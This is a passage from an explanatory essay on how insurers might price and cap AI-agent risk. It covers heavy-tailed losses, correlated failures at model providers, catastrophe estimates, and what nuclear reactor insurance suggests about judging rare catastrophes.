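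Insurers already carry the risk of AI losses, so they can't wait for these methods to mature. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a small market for AI cover growing alongside new exclusions. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, has published clauses that exclude losses from generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own exclusion.

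Knowing the exponent a matters less when a policy has a low payment limit. If a policy pays at most ten times x_min, the average payment is 4.3 times x_min at a = 0.7 and 2.5 times x_min at a = 1.4, so using the wrong exponent would make the price wrong by a factor of 1.7. If the policy paid up to a million times x_min, the same mistake would make the price wrong by a factor of 60.

Such mistakes are easy to make. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, estimated tails for 3,792 cyber losses by several methods. Some methods left out the largest losses because the reported sums may never have been paid in full. Depending on the method, premiums for the same risks ranged from affordable to so high that the risks were effectively uninsurable.

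A limit on each policy does not help much if thousands of policies pay out together. An insurer with 10,000 policies limited to $1 million each could still owe $10 billion after one failure at a model provider. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a lower bound on the variance of the average claim that holds however many customers the insurer has. If a shared failure happens in a given year with probability q and raises the average claim by D, the variance is at least q(1 − q)D². Suppose the average claim is $1,000 in a normal year and $100,000 in a year with a shared failure, which has a 1% chance. The average claim then has an expected value of $1,990 and a standard deviation of about $9,900, whether the insurer has ten thousand customers or ten million.

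*Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore recommends that insurers exclude failures of model providers from coverage for now, while they track how many of their customers depend on each provider and develop catastrophe scenarios. It predicts that the private market could cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to cover most of anything larger.

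Catastrophe scenarios can give a rough estimate of a loss, but the estimate depends on what they count. Trout lists estimates for an extreme cyber event in the United States that range from $24 billion to $1.1 trillion. The lowest covers only insured losses, while the highest covers five years of damage to the economy. Insurers need estimates of insured losses, while governments need estimates of the wider economic damage. Exclusions and low coverage limits protect insurers well, but they leave the largest losses with people who may know even less about those losses than insurers do.

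### What nuclear insurance suggests

Nuclear power offers some hope that insurers can judge the risk of a rare catastrophe with little data. Trout cites a 1981 study that used insurance premiums to infer that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). An official American study from 1975 had estimated once in 20,000. With 100 reactors, that would mean an accident every 200 years rather than every four. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

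The comparison may make the insurers look better at judging the risk than they were. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, after the official study but before the one based on premiums. Premiums also have to cover expenses and profit, so the risk they imply could be higher than insurers believed it was. But insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims, so this would explain a factor of about two, while the two estimates differ by a factor of 50.

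The insurers also had advantages that had little to do with statistics. They formed a pool, which spread possible losses over many years of premiums, and they inspected each site. In the available data, their safety ratings agreed with the regulator's reports. The insurers stood to lose money if they were too optimistic, and everyone knew what kind of accident to look for.

That last advantage seems to have been crucial. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurers do well with dangers they have identified and badly with those they have not. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while insurers covering business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost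 heavily.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear reactors. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. If the number of serious failures doubled every year, an insurer that charged the average cost of the past five years would collect only enough to cover about a fifth of the next year's losses. The insurer could also charge too much, since incidents per unit of use appear to be falling. In either case, several years of claims would come mostly from systems that few people still used.

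The inspections are easier to reproduce for AI than the claims record. An insurer can test an agent before covering it and again whenever the model changes, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends regular tests instead of yearly questionnaires. But most people who know how to run these tests work for AI companies. Trout suggests that the leading developers insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, which could draw on their staff and would give each developer a stake in the others' safety.

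Even if that worked as well as it did for reactors, it would answer only part of the question. The nuclear insurers judged how often a serious accident would happen, but they did not have to judge how bad the worst one could be, because policy limits capped their losses. Adjusted for inflation, those limits have barely risen since 1957, and the government agreed to cover losses above them.
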